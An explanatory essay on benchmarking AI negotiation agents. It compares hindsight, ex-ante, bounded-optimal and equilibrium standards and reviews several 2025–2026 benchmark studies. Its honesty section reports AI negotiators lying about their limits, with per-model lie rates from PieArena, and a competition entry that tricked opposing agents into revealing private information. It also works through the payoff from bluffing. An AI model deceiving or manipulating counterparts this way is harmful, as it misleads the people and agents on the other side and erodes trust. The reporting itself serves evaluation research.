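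Language models may also fail to use what they could learn from the other side's behaviour. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human negotiators with four leading models. The people adapted to the situation and inferred their opponents' positions, while the models opened at the extremes of the bargaining range and aimed for fixed targets regardless of context.

Sometimes a delegate can get information most easily by asking its principal. Suppose the delegate thinks the item is equally likely to be worth 100 or 160 to its principal. Without asking, its best offer is 80, which gains 50 on average. If it asks, it can offer 40 when the value is 100 and 80 when the value is 160, for an average gain of 55. If asking is free, a delegate that doesn't ask therefore has a policy gap of 5. The result of a single negotiation may not reveal this mistake, which is a reason to assess preparation directly,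 as SocialReasoning-Bench does with its due-diligence score.

### Whose probabilities?

With a single offer and no search, the best offer switches from 80 to 40 once the chance of a low-cost seller rises above one third. Allowing search adds a third possibility. Suppose the principal has met mostly expensive sellers and puts the chance of a low cost at 5%. The delegate has no information and assumes 50%, while an evaluator with records of past sales estimates 90%. The table shows each policy's value at these probabilities.

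| Who sets the odds | Chance of a low cost | Offer 40 | Offer 80 | Search, then offer the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 5% | 3 | 20 | 19 |
| Delegate | 50% | 30 | 20 | 37 |
| Evaluator | 90% | 54 | 20 | 53 |

The principal would offer 80, the delegate would search and the evaluator would offer 40. Each is right by their own odds.

The best policy is traditionally defined using the delegate's own beliefs. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) describe the classical idea of perfect rationality, in which an agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs and need not know everything. This standard is too lenient for delegates. A delegate that ignored the sales records in its own files and assumed that nearly every seller was expensive would offer 80 and have no policy gap. Russell and Subramanian's formal definition of perfect rationality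 averages over the designer's probabilities instead, so an agent can't improve its score by holding convenient beliefs.

Using the principal's beliefs respects the principal's authority, but people often hire a delegate because it knows the market better than they do. If the delegate has good evidence that low-cost sellers are common, it should tell the principal before acting on its own estimate or the principal's.

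The evaluator's data are probably the most accurate, but they can bring hindsight back into the comparison. The more the evaluator knows about a particular seller, the closer its odds come to certainty, and at certainty the ex-ante optimal value equals the hindsight-optimal value. The evaluator should therefore exclude sales records that the delegate could not have seen at the time.

A reasonable compromise is to use the odds supported by the evidence the delegate could reach at the time, including anything the principal told it. People can still disagree about those odds, so an evaluator should check how much the answer depends on them. At the three estimates in the table, the policy gap for offering 80 is 0, 17 or 34, and for offering 40 it is 17, 7 or 0. For searching, the gap is 1, 0 or 1, and it can never exceed 3 because searching always earns the hindsight-optimal value minus the cost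 of the search. A delegate that searched could defend its choice to all three people, unless one of them cared about risk as well as the average.

### What the delegate could have computed

A delegate can have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out the best policy, for example when it has several different items to sell.

Russell and Subramanian propose a standard that takes this into account, which they call bounded optimality. Let *V* be the expected value of an agent's behaviour over a set of situations. The two standards differ in what the agent can choose from:

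- A perfectly rational agent has the highest *V* of all possible rules that turn what it has perceived so far into an action.
- A bounded-optimal agent has the highest *V* of all the programs that its machine can run, including the effects of any delay while it computes.

Their example is tournament chess. A program could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but it would run out of time before it moved. Other programs that fit on the same computer would score more points, and the one that scores the most is bounded-optimal.

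Russell and Subramanian prove a simple rule for agents that choose from a fixed set of decision procedures and pay a constant cost for time. The best program runs the single procedure with the highest expected quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. Suppose a delegate has three procedures, and each minute costs the principal 0.1:

- A rule of thumb gains 20 immediately.
- A short calculation gains 30 after one minute, or 29.9 after the cost of time.
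- A simulation gains 33 after one hour, or 27 after the cost of time.

The bounded-optimal choice is the short calculation. An ideal negotiator that could find the simulation's answer instantly would gain 33, so a delegate that uses the rule of thumb falls 13 short. Limits on computation account for 3.1 of this shortfall, and choosing the wrong procedure accounts for the other 9.9. If the counterpart demanded an answer within 30 seconds, the rule of thumb would be the best program available, and limits on computation would account for all 13.

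The argument for excusing the computational part is that no programmer could have avoided it, and a benchmark that no program can reach is a poor test of how well someone designed a delegate.

The argument against using bounded optimality as the benchmark is that the principal bears the loss whatever its cause, and might have hired a better delegate. Bounded optimality is relative to a machine, so a very weak system can meet the standard and still negotiate badly. A principal choosing between two delegates should compare both with the same benchmark, even if one runs on a smaller computer. Bounded optimality is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether better software would help.

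Bounded optimality is also hard to measure. Das, a computer scientist, points out that it's unclear which set of problems an agent should expect to face, and that finding the best program for a given set is usually intractable. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the strict standard is probably hard to meet when there are many possible programs. They offer a looser one that applies in sufficiently complex environments. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine.

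A more practical test is to look for a program that did better in the same negotiation. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2026) compared people, several leading language models and custom Bayesian programs, which update probabilities as they receive evidence, in bargaining games under identical conditions. The Bayesian programs made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they gained the most. A computer could therefore find a more profitable policy than the language models used, although people had customised the programs for the task. It is fairer to hold a delegate to the program's result if the delegate can write and run such a program itself.

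Changing the software around a model can also reveal avoidable losses. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on cases from a business-school negotiation course. They ran each model alone and with added software that prompted it to keep private notes on the negotiation and plan its next message. When two copies of Grok 3 negotiated a job offer, they achieved 85% of the largest possible joint gain without the software and 96% with it. The model was therefore capable of more than it achieved alone, though the extra steps used more computation. GPT-5 achieved 96% alone and did not improve significantly with the software. These joint gains don't show how much either principal would have received.

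### Should the ideal negotiator be honest?

The hindsight-optimal deal depends on what the counterpart would have accepted, regardless of how the delegate finds that out. A delegate that learns the seller's cost by deceit scores as well as one that learns it through research, and better than an honest delegate that can't learn it.

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a competition in which participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators bargained with one another more than 180,000 times over a chair, a rental contract and a job. One entry, described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), tricked opposing agents into disclosing private information and was among the best at claiming value for itself. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh, 2026)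 notes that the tactic would not work the same way on people, who would probably recognise the request as inappropriate.

Other entries show that a delegate can gain from what it learns without this kind of trick, and that aggression can backfire. One was instructed to build rapport, listen carefully and use what it learned to get as much value as possible. According to MIT Sloan, it was good at both reaching deals and claiming value. Another was instructed to be ruthless and ignore fairness, and it struggled to claim value because its counterparts often walked away.

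*PieArena* measured dishonesty more systematically, using a language model as a judge to compare each negotiator's statements with its private instructions. The judge counted invented facts and false claims about the negotiator's own limits as lies, but not opinions, vague statements or low offers. In one case, a homeowner's agent could pay a contractor up to $17,000 but described an offer of about $9,500 as its maximum. The contractor's agent would have accepted $7,000 but called $8,875 its absolute bottom line.

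Without the added software, Grok 4 told about 11 lies per 100 messages and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 50 lies per 100 messages in price-only negotiations, compared with 23 in negotiations over several issues, but Gemini 3 Pro told fewer, 24 compared with 48.

In 3,270 multi-issue deals, telling one more lie per message than the counterpart was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the joint gain. The most and least deceptive models differed on average by only about a third of a lie per message, which corresponds to roughly one percentage point of the gain. The analysis does not prove that lying caused the better results, and it covers only deals that left both sides better off, so it excludes any negotiations that failed because of a lie.

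A second AI judge rated each negotiator's reputation, meaning how suitable they would be for repeat business, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score 0.1 higher than the counterpart's was associated with getting about 2.3 percentage points less of the joint gain. Judging delegates only by the principal's share of a single deal may therefore favour those that other people would not want to deal with again.

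The evaluator's rules on deception also change the ex-ante benchmark. If the ideal policy can trick the 40-or-80 seller into revealing its cost, the benchmark is 40. An honest delegate that offers 40 then has a policy gap of 10, as if its refusal to deceive were a mistake. If the ideal policy must be honest, the benchmark is 30 and a delegate that uses the trick has a policy gap of −10. A policy gap can be negative only if the delegate did something that the benchmark forbids, so the evaluator should record it as a breach of the rules, not as an exceptional result.

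The deception does not always hurt the counterpart. If half of sellers have low costs, the best honest offer is 40, which leaves the low-cost seller with no gain and loses the deal with the high-cost seller. Tricking the seller recovers the lost deal and leaves neither type worse off. If only a quarter of sellers have low costs, the best honest offer is 80, which leaves a low-cost seller with a gain of 40. The trick is again worth 10 on average to the principal, but all of it now comes out of the low-cost seller's gain.

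A delegate can be honest in this sense without revealing everything. If it told the seller that the item was worth 100 to the principal, the seller could hold out for a price close to 100. The delegate can make the ex-ante optimal offer of 40 without saying anything false, so requiring the ideal policy to be honest leaves the ex-ante benchmark at 30.

A principal could object that this restriction is expensive when the other side is lying, or that bluffing about one's limits is a normal part of bargaining. An evaluator can at least calculate what the restriction costs by comparing the best policy with and without the tactic. For example, the delegate that can offer 40 and then 80 faces a one-in-four chance that a refusal ends the talks. If it falsely calls the offer of 40 final and the low-cost seller believes it, the delegate gains an average of 37.5, compared with 30 when the offer really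 is final. The bluff is therefore worth 7.5.

The bluff stops working once sellers learn to expect it. Both types then refuse 40 and wait for 80, and the delegate gains only 15. The delegate may also lose the option of a genuine final offer of 40, because the low-cost seller will accept 40 only if it believes no better offer is coming.

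## What do tests of AI negotiators compare them with, and what do they find?

A delegate that takes 40% of the bargaining range may have bargained badly, or as well as anyone could have against that counterpart. Whether a test can distinguish these cases depends on what it compares the delegate with, and three recent studies use different comparisons. *SocialReasoning-Bench* (Microsoft Research, May 2026) scores each deal by where it falls in the bargaining range. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, which calculates the best policy against a simulated counterpart. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares pairs of models with the equilibrium of a supply-chain game.

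| Study | Counterpart | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research | A language model | The best price in the bargaining range (hindsight) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A program with published rules | The best policy for someone who knows the rules but not the counterpart's type |
| Liang and Xu | Another language model | Equilibrium play by both sides |

The models they tested came out between 2024 and the first half of 2026, so the scores may not hold for later models.

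### Scoring a deal by its place in the range

In Microsoft's marketplace task, an AI buyer haggles with an AI seller over one product for at most ten rounds. Each side has a private reservation price, and the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's reservation price. The test measures what Microsoft Research calls outcome optimality. If the buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would take 40, the buyer scores 1 for a price of 40, 0.25 for a price of 85 and 0 for a price of 100. This is the hindsight-optimal benchmark, in which the best possible result is a deal at the other side's reservation price. A price above the buyer's limit also scores 0, so the score doesn't show whether the buyer overpaid or broke even.

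In a second task, an assistant handles a meeting request for a user who rates each time slot between 0 and 1. The person requesting the meeting has the opposite preferences. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the first slot requested always clashes with something on the user's calendar.

Microsoft Research added a second score because an agent that accepts the first offer without checking anything will do well if that offer happens to be good. This due-diligence score is the share of the agent's decisions that match what a rule-based "reasonable agent" would have done at the same point. The reasonable agent gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favours its principal, and concedes only when it has exhausted the better options.

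Splitting both scores at 0.5 gives four categories:

| | Outcome of 0.5 or more | Outcome below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diligence of 0.5 or more | Robust | Ineffective |
| Diligence below 0.5 | Lucky | Negligent |

The tests covered GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always against a counterpart run by Gemini 3 Flash. In the calendar task, the models were robust from 63% of the time for GPT-4.1 to 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the marketplace, almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models had outcome scores at or near zero. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they followed a sensible process but still paid close to the most their principals would accept.

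### Weak buyers or an unreachable score?

The "ineffective" label can apply to a delegate that made no mistake. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 but this seller never goes below 75. A delegate following the best possible policy then pays 75 and scores 25/60, or 0.42. It would be labelled ineffective every time, although its policy gap is zero. In the sealed-offer game described earlier, the buyer's best reply also obtained only 42% of the hindsight-optimal value.

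Microsoft Research did not calculate the best policy against its Gemini seller, so the best achievable score is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it was well above zero.

A buyer about to pay its full reservation price loses nothing by holding out. If a deal would score only 0.02, the buyer could instead insist on the middle of the range and walk away if the seller refuses. It would do just as well on average if the seller agreed 4% of the time. Scores near zero are therefore close to the best available only if the seller almost never concedes.

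GPT-5.4's marketplace score also rose by 0.12 when the researchers explicitly told the models to consult every source and push for the best possible outcome. GPT-4.1 barely improved. Unless the increase was noise, GPT-5.4's policy gap under the basic instructions was at least 0.12 of the range, because the seller and the model were the same in both cases.

In some of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash played both sides, with a higher reasoning setting as the buyer, but the seller still took nearly everything. A difference in general ability can't explain that result, so the cause must lie in how the model behaves as a buyer or in the set-up. The seller may come down from its high opening price and the buyer accept the first price within its limit. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes related habits in language models, including disclosing information too early and preferring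 a bad agreement to none.

The marketplace scores therefore suggest that the buyers are weak, but not how weak, because the best policy against this seller might score 0.2 or 0.8. One easy check would be to run the rule-based reasonable agent against the same seller and report its outcome score. Another would be to train a buyer for the task, since the best policy would score at least as high as the trained buyer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, published in August, trains a small model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation, including Microsoft's marketplace.

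### A counterpart whose best reply can be calculated

Zhang and colleagues replaced the AI counterpart with a program. A language model, GPT-5.2, puts the program's moves into words but doesn't influence prices or decisions. The evaluated model negotiates a single price over up to ten rounds, half the time as the buyer and half as the seller.

The program's type consists of a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation price. The probability that it accepts any other offer rises with the quality of the offer, the closeness of the deadline and its urgency. If it neither accepts nor leaves, it makes a counter-offer. A neutral program of average urgency typically moves about a quarter of the way from its last offer towards its reservation price, and it moves less if the other side has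 been conceding quickly.

The counterparts fall into six families, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent offers and in whether the tone of their messages reveals their stance. Each of the 13 language models played the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal.

Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the possible deals. Their shares of the bargaining range varied much more, from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6, with failed deals counted as zero. The thirteenth model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, closed about half of the possible deals and got a share of 0.189. A simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer got 0.387.

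These shares use the same hindsight comparison as Microsoft's outcome score. Here, though, the program's rules are known, so the researchers could also calculate what a very good negotiator would have earned. They call this negotiator the oracle, but it is a reference policy that has to infer the counterpart's type from the counterpart's behaviour.

The calculation uses backward induction, which solves the last round first:

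1. If there is no deal after round ten, the agent gains nothing.
2. In round ten, the agent can accept the counterpart's current price, leave, or make a final offer. The value of an offer is the agent's gain from it, multiplied by the chance of acceptance and averaged over the possible types. The best option gives the value of reaching round ten with a particular set of beliefs and a particular history of offers.
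3. In round nine, an offer has the same immediate value, plus the chance of a counter-offer multiplied by the value of reaching round ten after it. That value depends on what the counter-offer would reveal, so the calculation updates the probabilities of the types for each possible reply.
4. Repeating this step back to round one gives the best action in every situation.

The same reasoning produces the earlier plan of offering 40 and then 80 to a seller whose cost is either 40 or 80, provided that the low-cost seller accepts 40 at once. If the first offer fails, the delegate knows that the cost is 80, so it should offer 80. Counting that second chance, opening at 40 is worth 37.5, whereas offering 80 immediately is worth 20.

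Zhang and colleagues do the same with roughly 300 types, 50 prices and 450 counter-offer signals per round. Some replies are very informative. For example, the program walks out only if an offer is beyond its reservation price, so a walkout rules out every type that would have gained from the offer.

### What share does the reference policy obtain?

Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.694 of the bargaining range but earned 76.3% of the reference policy's value. The paper doesn't state the reference policy's own share of the range, but three sets of figures imply that it is about 0.9:

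- Dividing 0.694 by 0.763 gives 0.91. This is approximate because the two scores weight negotiations differently.
- The reference policy gains 15.00 per negotiation on average. A third of the negotiations are worth nothing to anyone, so it gains 22.5 in each of the others. The median bargaining range is 24.6 wide, and 22.5/24.6 is also 0.91.
- In a separate experiment, an automatic optimiser rewrote GPT-5's instructions. GPT-5's score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of its distance to the reference policy. The reference policy must therefore have scored about 0.94. That score also gives full marks for leaving when no deal is possible, and removing those cases brings it down to 0.91.

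Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, fell 0.31 short of the hindsight-optimal value. On these estimates, about 0.09 of that is the information gap and 0.22 is the gap to the reference policy. If the reference policy is a fair comparison, most of the shortfall did not come from lacking the counterpart's private information.

An information gap of 0.09 is small compared with the earlier examples, in which the best single offer fell 25% or 50% short of the hindsight-optimal value. The agent in this test has ten rounds, and the counterpart's offers move towards its reservation price. Asking for too much also carries little risk, because the counterpart can't walk out before round five and never walks out over an offer it could profitably accept. It also doesn't hold out because it expects a better offer, as the low-cost seller did in the previous section.

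In this test, a negotiator who knew the counterpart's reservation price could take almost the whole range. If the agent offers exactly that price in every round to a neutral counterpart of average urgency, the published formulas give an acceptance chance of about 30% in the first round, rising to 62% in the tenth. Outside the adversarial family, the chance of ten refusals in a row is about one in a thousand. An informed negotiator can therefore realistically aim for the counterpart's reservation price here, but nobody has shown that this is realistic against Microsoft's seller.

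GPT-5's results confirm this, since it took 0.967 of the range when the researchers told it the counterpart's full type. This result also helps to settle an ambiguity in the paper, which calls the reference policy "full-information" in some places but formally defines it as working from uncertain beliefs. The reference policy obtained only 0.91, and a policy that knew every type should have obtained at least as much as GPT-5 did, which suggests that the formal definition is the accurate one.

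### What the reference policy knows

The reference policy is not quite the ex-ante optimal policy, because it has information that the models lack. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that it is given the tone (positive, neutral or negative) and posture (conceding, holding or pressing) that the program chose for each message, while the models have to infer them from the text. The measured gap is therefore an upper limit on the gap between the models and the best policy that reads the same messages. This advantage matters in only three of the six families, since the tone and posture of offers never vary in the others.

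The reference policy has two other advantages that may matter more. Its calculations use the settings of the particular family it faces. They also use the formulas that govern the program's behaviour and the odds of each type. A model in the main test starts each negotiation without any of this information.

An experiment with GPT-5 gives an idea of what this knowledge is worth. The researchers added information to its instructions in stages, here with the counterpart's written messages switched off:

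| What GPT-5 knew about the counterpart | Share of the range |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its offers and decisions | 0.558 |
| The formulas and the settings of all the families | 0.610 |
| Also its family | 0.608 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 |
| Also its reservation price | 0.967 |

Giving GPT-5 the formulas raised its score by about 0.05, but the score remained far below 0.91. A policy that used the formulas perfectly might gain more, so the 0.05 gain doesn't measure how much of the reference policy's lead comes from knowing them.

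Whether to excuse the rest depends on whose probabilities the evaluator uses, as discussed in the previous section. The reference policy can be used as it is to estimate what an experienced negotiator could earn in this market. Judging whether a newcomer made good use of what it had been told would require a lower benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues do not calculate.

Some of the models' losses are mistakes by either standard. In each of two pairs of families, both families have the same rules for prices and acceptance and differ mainly in their messages. The messages reveal the counterpart's stance in one family and are always neutral in the other. A model could do equally well in both on average by ignoring the tone. All 13 models took less of the range when the messages were informative, by 0.009 to 0.072, though the difference was statistically clear for only nine. The researchers suggest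 that the models conceded too much to friendly counterparts and responded badly to pressure.

The rewritten instructions for GPT-5 provide similar evidence. The optimiser saw only what a deployed agent would see, and the new instructions gave ordinary advice, such as opening ambitiously and making smaller concessions over time. With these instructions, GPT-5 closed fewer deals but earned more overall. The optimiser had 72 practice negotiations to learn from, so part of the improvement may come from a better estimate of the odds.

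The ranking of the models doesn't seem to depend much on the prior. In a second version of the test, Zhang and colleagues based the prices on 831 Amazon products. The typical bargaining range shrank from about 25% of the permitted prices to 1.3%, but the order of the 11 models they retested was largely the same. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, with a score of 0.710.

### Inference, uncertainty and control

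Knowing that a model falls short of the reference policy doesn't explain why. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some of the models extra information and measured how much more they earned. There are four conditions:

- In the base condition, the model sees only the counterpart's offers and messages.
- In the posterior condition, it also receives a summary of the correct probabilities after each round, including the expected reservation price, a 90% range for it and the chance of each stance.
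- In the revealed-type condition, the researchers tell the model the counterpart's actual type.
- The last condition replaces the model with the reference policy.

Writing *U* for the average gain in each condition, they split the gap as follows:

*U*(reference) − *U*(base) = [*U*(posterior) − *U*(base)] + [*U*(revealed) − *U*(posterior)] + [*U*(reference) − *U*(revealed)]

They call the three parts inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is how much the model gains from having correct beliefs, uncertainty is how much more it gains from having certainty, and control is the remaining gap between it and the reference policy. They conclude that uncertainty is the main limit on Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, and that control is the main limit on GPT-4o-mini.

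The sum is always correct because the intermediate terms cancel, but the middle part doesn't measure a fault in the model. The revealed-type condition gives the model information that the reference policy doesn't have, so switching to this condition adds some of the information gap, which the last step then subtracts.

For example, suppose a delegate facing the seller whose cost is 40 or 80 makes the ex-ante optimal offer of 40 unless it is told the cost, in which case it offers exactly that amount. It gains 30 in the base condition, 30 when told that the odds are even, and 40 when told the cost. The reference policy also gains 30, so the gap between the two is zero, but the formula splits it into an uncertainty part of 10 and a control part of −10.

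Suppose a delegate offers 80 unless it knows the cost. It gains 20, 20 and 40 in the three conditions, so inference is 0, uncertainty is 20 and control is −10, or 0%, 200% and −100% of its gap of 10. The split attributes the gap to uncertainty, but the delegate's only mistake was choosing the wrong offer even though it knew the odds.

A simpler split avoids this by leaving out the revealed-type condition. The first part is still inference. The second part, *U*(reference) − *U*(posterior), equals uncertainty plus control and compares the model with the reference policy when both have the same beliefs about the counterpart. The next table applies this split to the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report, with any missing part calculated by subtracting the others from 100%.

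| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control | Acting on correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% | 99% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% | 106% |

On this reading, the main problem for all four models is that they choose worse offers than the reference policy does, even with correct beliefs about the counterpart. This may be partly because they still don't know the formulas that determine how each type responds.

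A model can misread its counterpart and still have a small inference part. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the counterpart's stance, out of three options, only 46% of the time, yet correcting its beliefs hardly changed its earnings. This suggests that it made little use of those beliefs.

The revealed-type condition is still informative when compared with the hindsight-optimal value, which a model that knows the counterpart's type should be able to approach. GPT-5 did so, scoring 0.967, while GPT-4o-mini scored only about 0.18 with the same information. GPT-4o-mini's difficulty is therefore in acting on what it knows, as the researchers conclude.

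### A "regret rate" measured in hindsight

The same paper also reports a "regret rate", which uses a different comparison from the 76.3%. In this part of the test, the agent is a merchant who buys up to 50 units of a product to resell. The regret rate is 1 minus the ratio of the merchant's total profit to the total of the best feasible profits, over all the scenarios in which a worthwhile deal existed. The best feasible profit in each scenario depends on the supplier's actual reservation price, so the regret rate compares the merchant's results with the hindsight-optimal deals.

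Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 with a regret rate of 29%. The best fixed rule earned $48,776 with a regret rate of 50%, and GPT-4o-mini's regret rate was 80%. Some of the profit Claude missed is due to an information gap, which the regret rate doesn't separate out, so a better negotiator could not necessarily have earned all of it.

### Equilibrium as a benchmark

Liang and Xu study two language models that bargain with each other, so there is no fixed program to calculate a best reply against. Their game comes from a 2015 paper by Feng and colleagues. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. The buyer and seller take turns proposing contracts that state a quantity and a total payment, and a deal is worth less the longer it takes to reach.

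The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every point in the game, given its beliefs, and each side updates its beliefs from the other's moves by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The models received the payoff formulas, the odds of each level of demand and the cost of delay, but no advice about which contracts to offer. They had much more of the relevant information than the models in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

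In 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, 98.9% ended in agreement. Not counting the cost of delay, the contracts achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. This percentage is a hindsight measure for the two sides together, because the largest joint gain is calculated as if everyone knew the demand. The equilibrium is the benchmark for speed and for how the parties divide the gain.

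The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. If each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10%, for example, agreeing in the third round instead of the first would reduce it by 19%. With the discount rates in the study, the loss from delay was between 21% and 34% of the largest joint gain. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, not an estimate of the loss in practice, where two programs might exchange several offers in minutes.

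The strongest models were further from the equilibrium number of rounds but achieved more of the possible joint gain. The providers' flagship models took 3.25 rounds and reached 98.9% of that gain, while the weakest tier took 2.75 rounds and reached 91.0%. The stronger models seem to have used the extra rounds to find better contracts. Distance from equilibrium is therefore not a reliable measure of quality when delay does little harm.

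The clearest failures were contracts that lost one side money, which can be detected without calculating an equilibrium. One side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between models of the weakest tier, 0.6% of those between middle-tier models, and none of those between flagship models. Both sides had the formulas for their profits and could have refused, so these contracts were mistakes under any of the benchmarks. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models add an automatic profit check before signing a contract.

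### Why equilibrium play may not be the best reply

Against a counterpart that doesn't play the equilibrium, an equilibrium strategy may earn less than another strategy would.

For example, the seller from the earlier section refuses unequal splits. If both sides cared only about money, the equilibrium final offer would equal the seller's cost of 40. This seller always refuses that offer, so a delegate that departs from the equilibrium and offers 70 serves its principal better.

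The equilibrium can also be too low a benchmark. Some of the weaker models in the supply-chain study accepted contracts that lost them money. If a seller with a cost of 40 would mistakenly accept 30, a buyer who makes the equilibrium offer of 40 pays 10 more than necessary. A delegate that offered 30 would even exceed the hindsight-optimal value if the evaluator had calculated that value from the seller's cost rather than from what the seller would accept.

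Real AI counterparts differ enough for this to matter. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with others from the same company, the buyer got 40% of the joint gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When flagship models from different companies negotiated, Qwen got 27% as the seller, while Gemini got 48% as the seller and 67% as the buyer. Swapping the two models' roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

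How firm a delegate should be may therefore depend on which company's model it faces. A buyer's delegate facing Qwen can probably ask for more than the equilibrium would give it, but how much more can't be determined from a single split. Measuring that would require trying different policies against the same seller.

General ability only partly predicted which models did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. But across companies, Qwen's flagship was the weakest seller despite being highly capable. These differences also make it hard to assign blame, because either side could have caused a slow agreement or a lopsided split.

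Delegates may also gain from following the equilibrium of a different game. In theory, the more patient side gets a better deal. A principal can instruct its delegate to negotiate as if the principal were more or less patient than it really is, and Liang and Xu find that choosing this patience level well increases the principal's actual payoff. The instructed patience levels accounted for 90% of the variation that the study's design could explain in how the parties divided the gain. Both sides knew these levels in advance, so part of the benefit comes from convincing the counterpart that the delegate can wait.

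An equilibrium is a more useful benchmark than a best reply to one opponent when the counterpart is unknown but likely to be sophisticated, or when it will adapt to any weakness it finds. It also provides a common reference for many pairs of models, which a best reply can't do. But a game may have several equilibria, as the sealed-offer game does, and the evaluator then has to justify choosing one.

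### Realistic counterparts and known benchmarks

Evaluators currently have to give up some realism to get a benchmark they can calculate. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (July 2026) criticises both approaches. When a language model plays the counterpart, as in Microsoft's test, the results depend on which model it is. When the counterpart is a fixed program, as in the test by Zhang and colleagues, the evaluator can attribute the results to the agent, but the agents in that test negotiate for themselves, with no principal who could instruct them, share private information or refuse consent.

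*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* places the agent between a simulated principal and a counterpart whose economic behaviour follows a script. With a script, an evaluator can in principle calculate the best policy and also check whether the agent kept its principal's secrets. However, that policy may do poorly against a real seller, who can notice that a buyer never walks away or remember what the buyer paid last time.

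## How can the policy gap be estimated from real negotiations?

The policy gap is a difference between two averages, so it can't be estimated from a single negotiation. Against the seller whose cost is 40 or 80, a delegate that offers 40 gains either 60 or nothing. A worse delegate that makes the same offer but fails to close some of its deals has the same two possible results, and differs only in how often it gets each one.

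Suppose the worse delegate loses a third of its deals with willing sellers, perhaps because it misses deadlines. Half of sellers are willing to take 40, so the delegate gains 60 in a third of its negotiations and averages 20. The ex-ante optimal policy averages 30, so the policy gap is 10.

The standard deviation of this delegate's results is 60 × √(1/3 × 2/3), or 28.3. The standard error of its average over *n* negotiations is 28.3/√*n*. By a common convention, a difference counts as real if it is at least two standard errors from zero. A difference of 10 meets this threshold when *n* is at least 32.

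With 32 negotiations, the evaluator has only about an even chance of detecting the gap, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 10 as above it. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many negotiations. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. With the same standard deviation, a gap of 1 would need 3,200 negotiations to reach two standard errors.

Comparing language models takes many repetitions, even in very simple games. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play five games against each other. The share of differences between models that they could detect levelled off at about 150 repetitions per matchup. By contrast, they cite about five repetitions as enough to make question-and-answer tests much more stable.

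All these numbers assume independent negotiations. Ten negotiations with one supplier provide less evidence than ten with different suppliers, because that supplier's quirks affect all ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping by passage. Reducing it to the smaller figure would take about nine times as many passages.

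### Using the hindsight deal to remove luck

Part of the noise comes from which sellers the delegate happens to meet. If 20 of the 32 sellers have low costs, the bungling delegate's expected average gain is 25 instead of 20. An evaluator who learns each seller's cost afterwards can correct for this by subtracting the hindsight-optimal value from each gain.

| What happens | Probability | Gain | Hindsight value | Gain minus hindsight value |
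|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost seller, deal closed | 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Low-cost seller, deal bungled | 1/6 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| High-cost seller refuses | 1/2 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The last column averages −20, with a standard deviation of 20. Adding back the average hindsight value of 40 gives the delegate's average gain of 20, as before, but the evaluator needs 16 negotiations instead of 32.

The hindsight-optimal deal is still the wrong standard for this delegate, which could not have been expected to gain 40. The evaluator compares the delegate's average gain with 30 and uses the hindsight value only to measure how lucky the delegate was with its sellers. The hindsight value measures that luck better than the ex-ante optimal policy does. The bungling delegate gains 40 more on average from a low-cost seller than from a high-cost one, and the hindsight values also differ by 40. The optimal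 policy, a reliable offer of 40, has gains that differ by 60, so subtracting them overcorrects. This leaves a standard deviation of 22.4, and the evaluator would need 20 negotiations.

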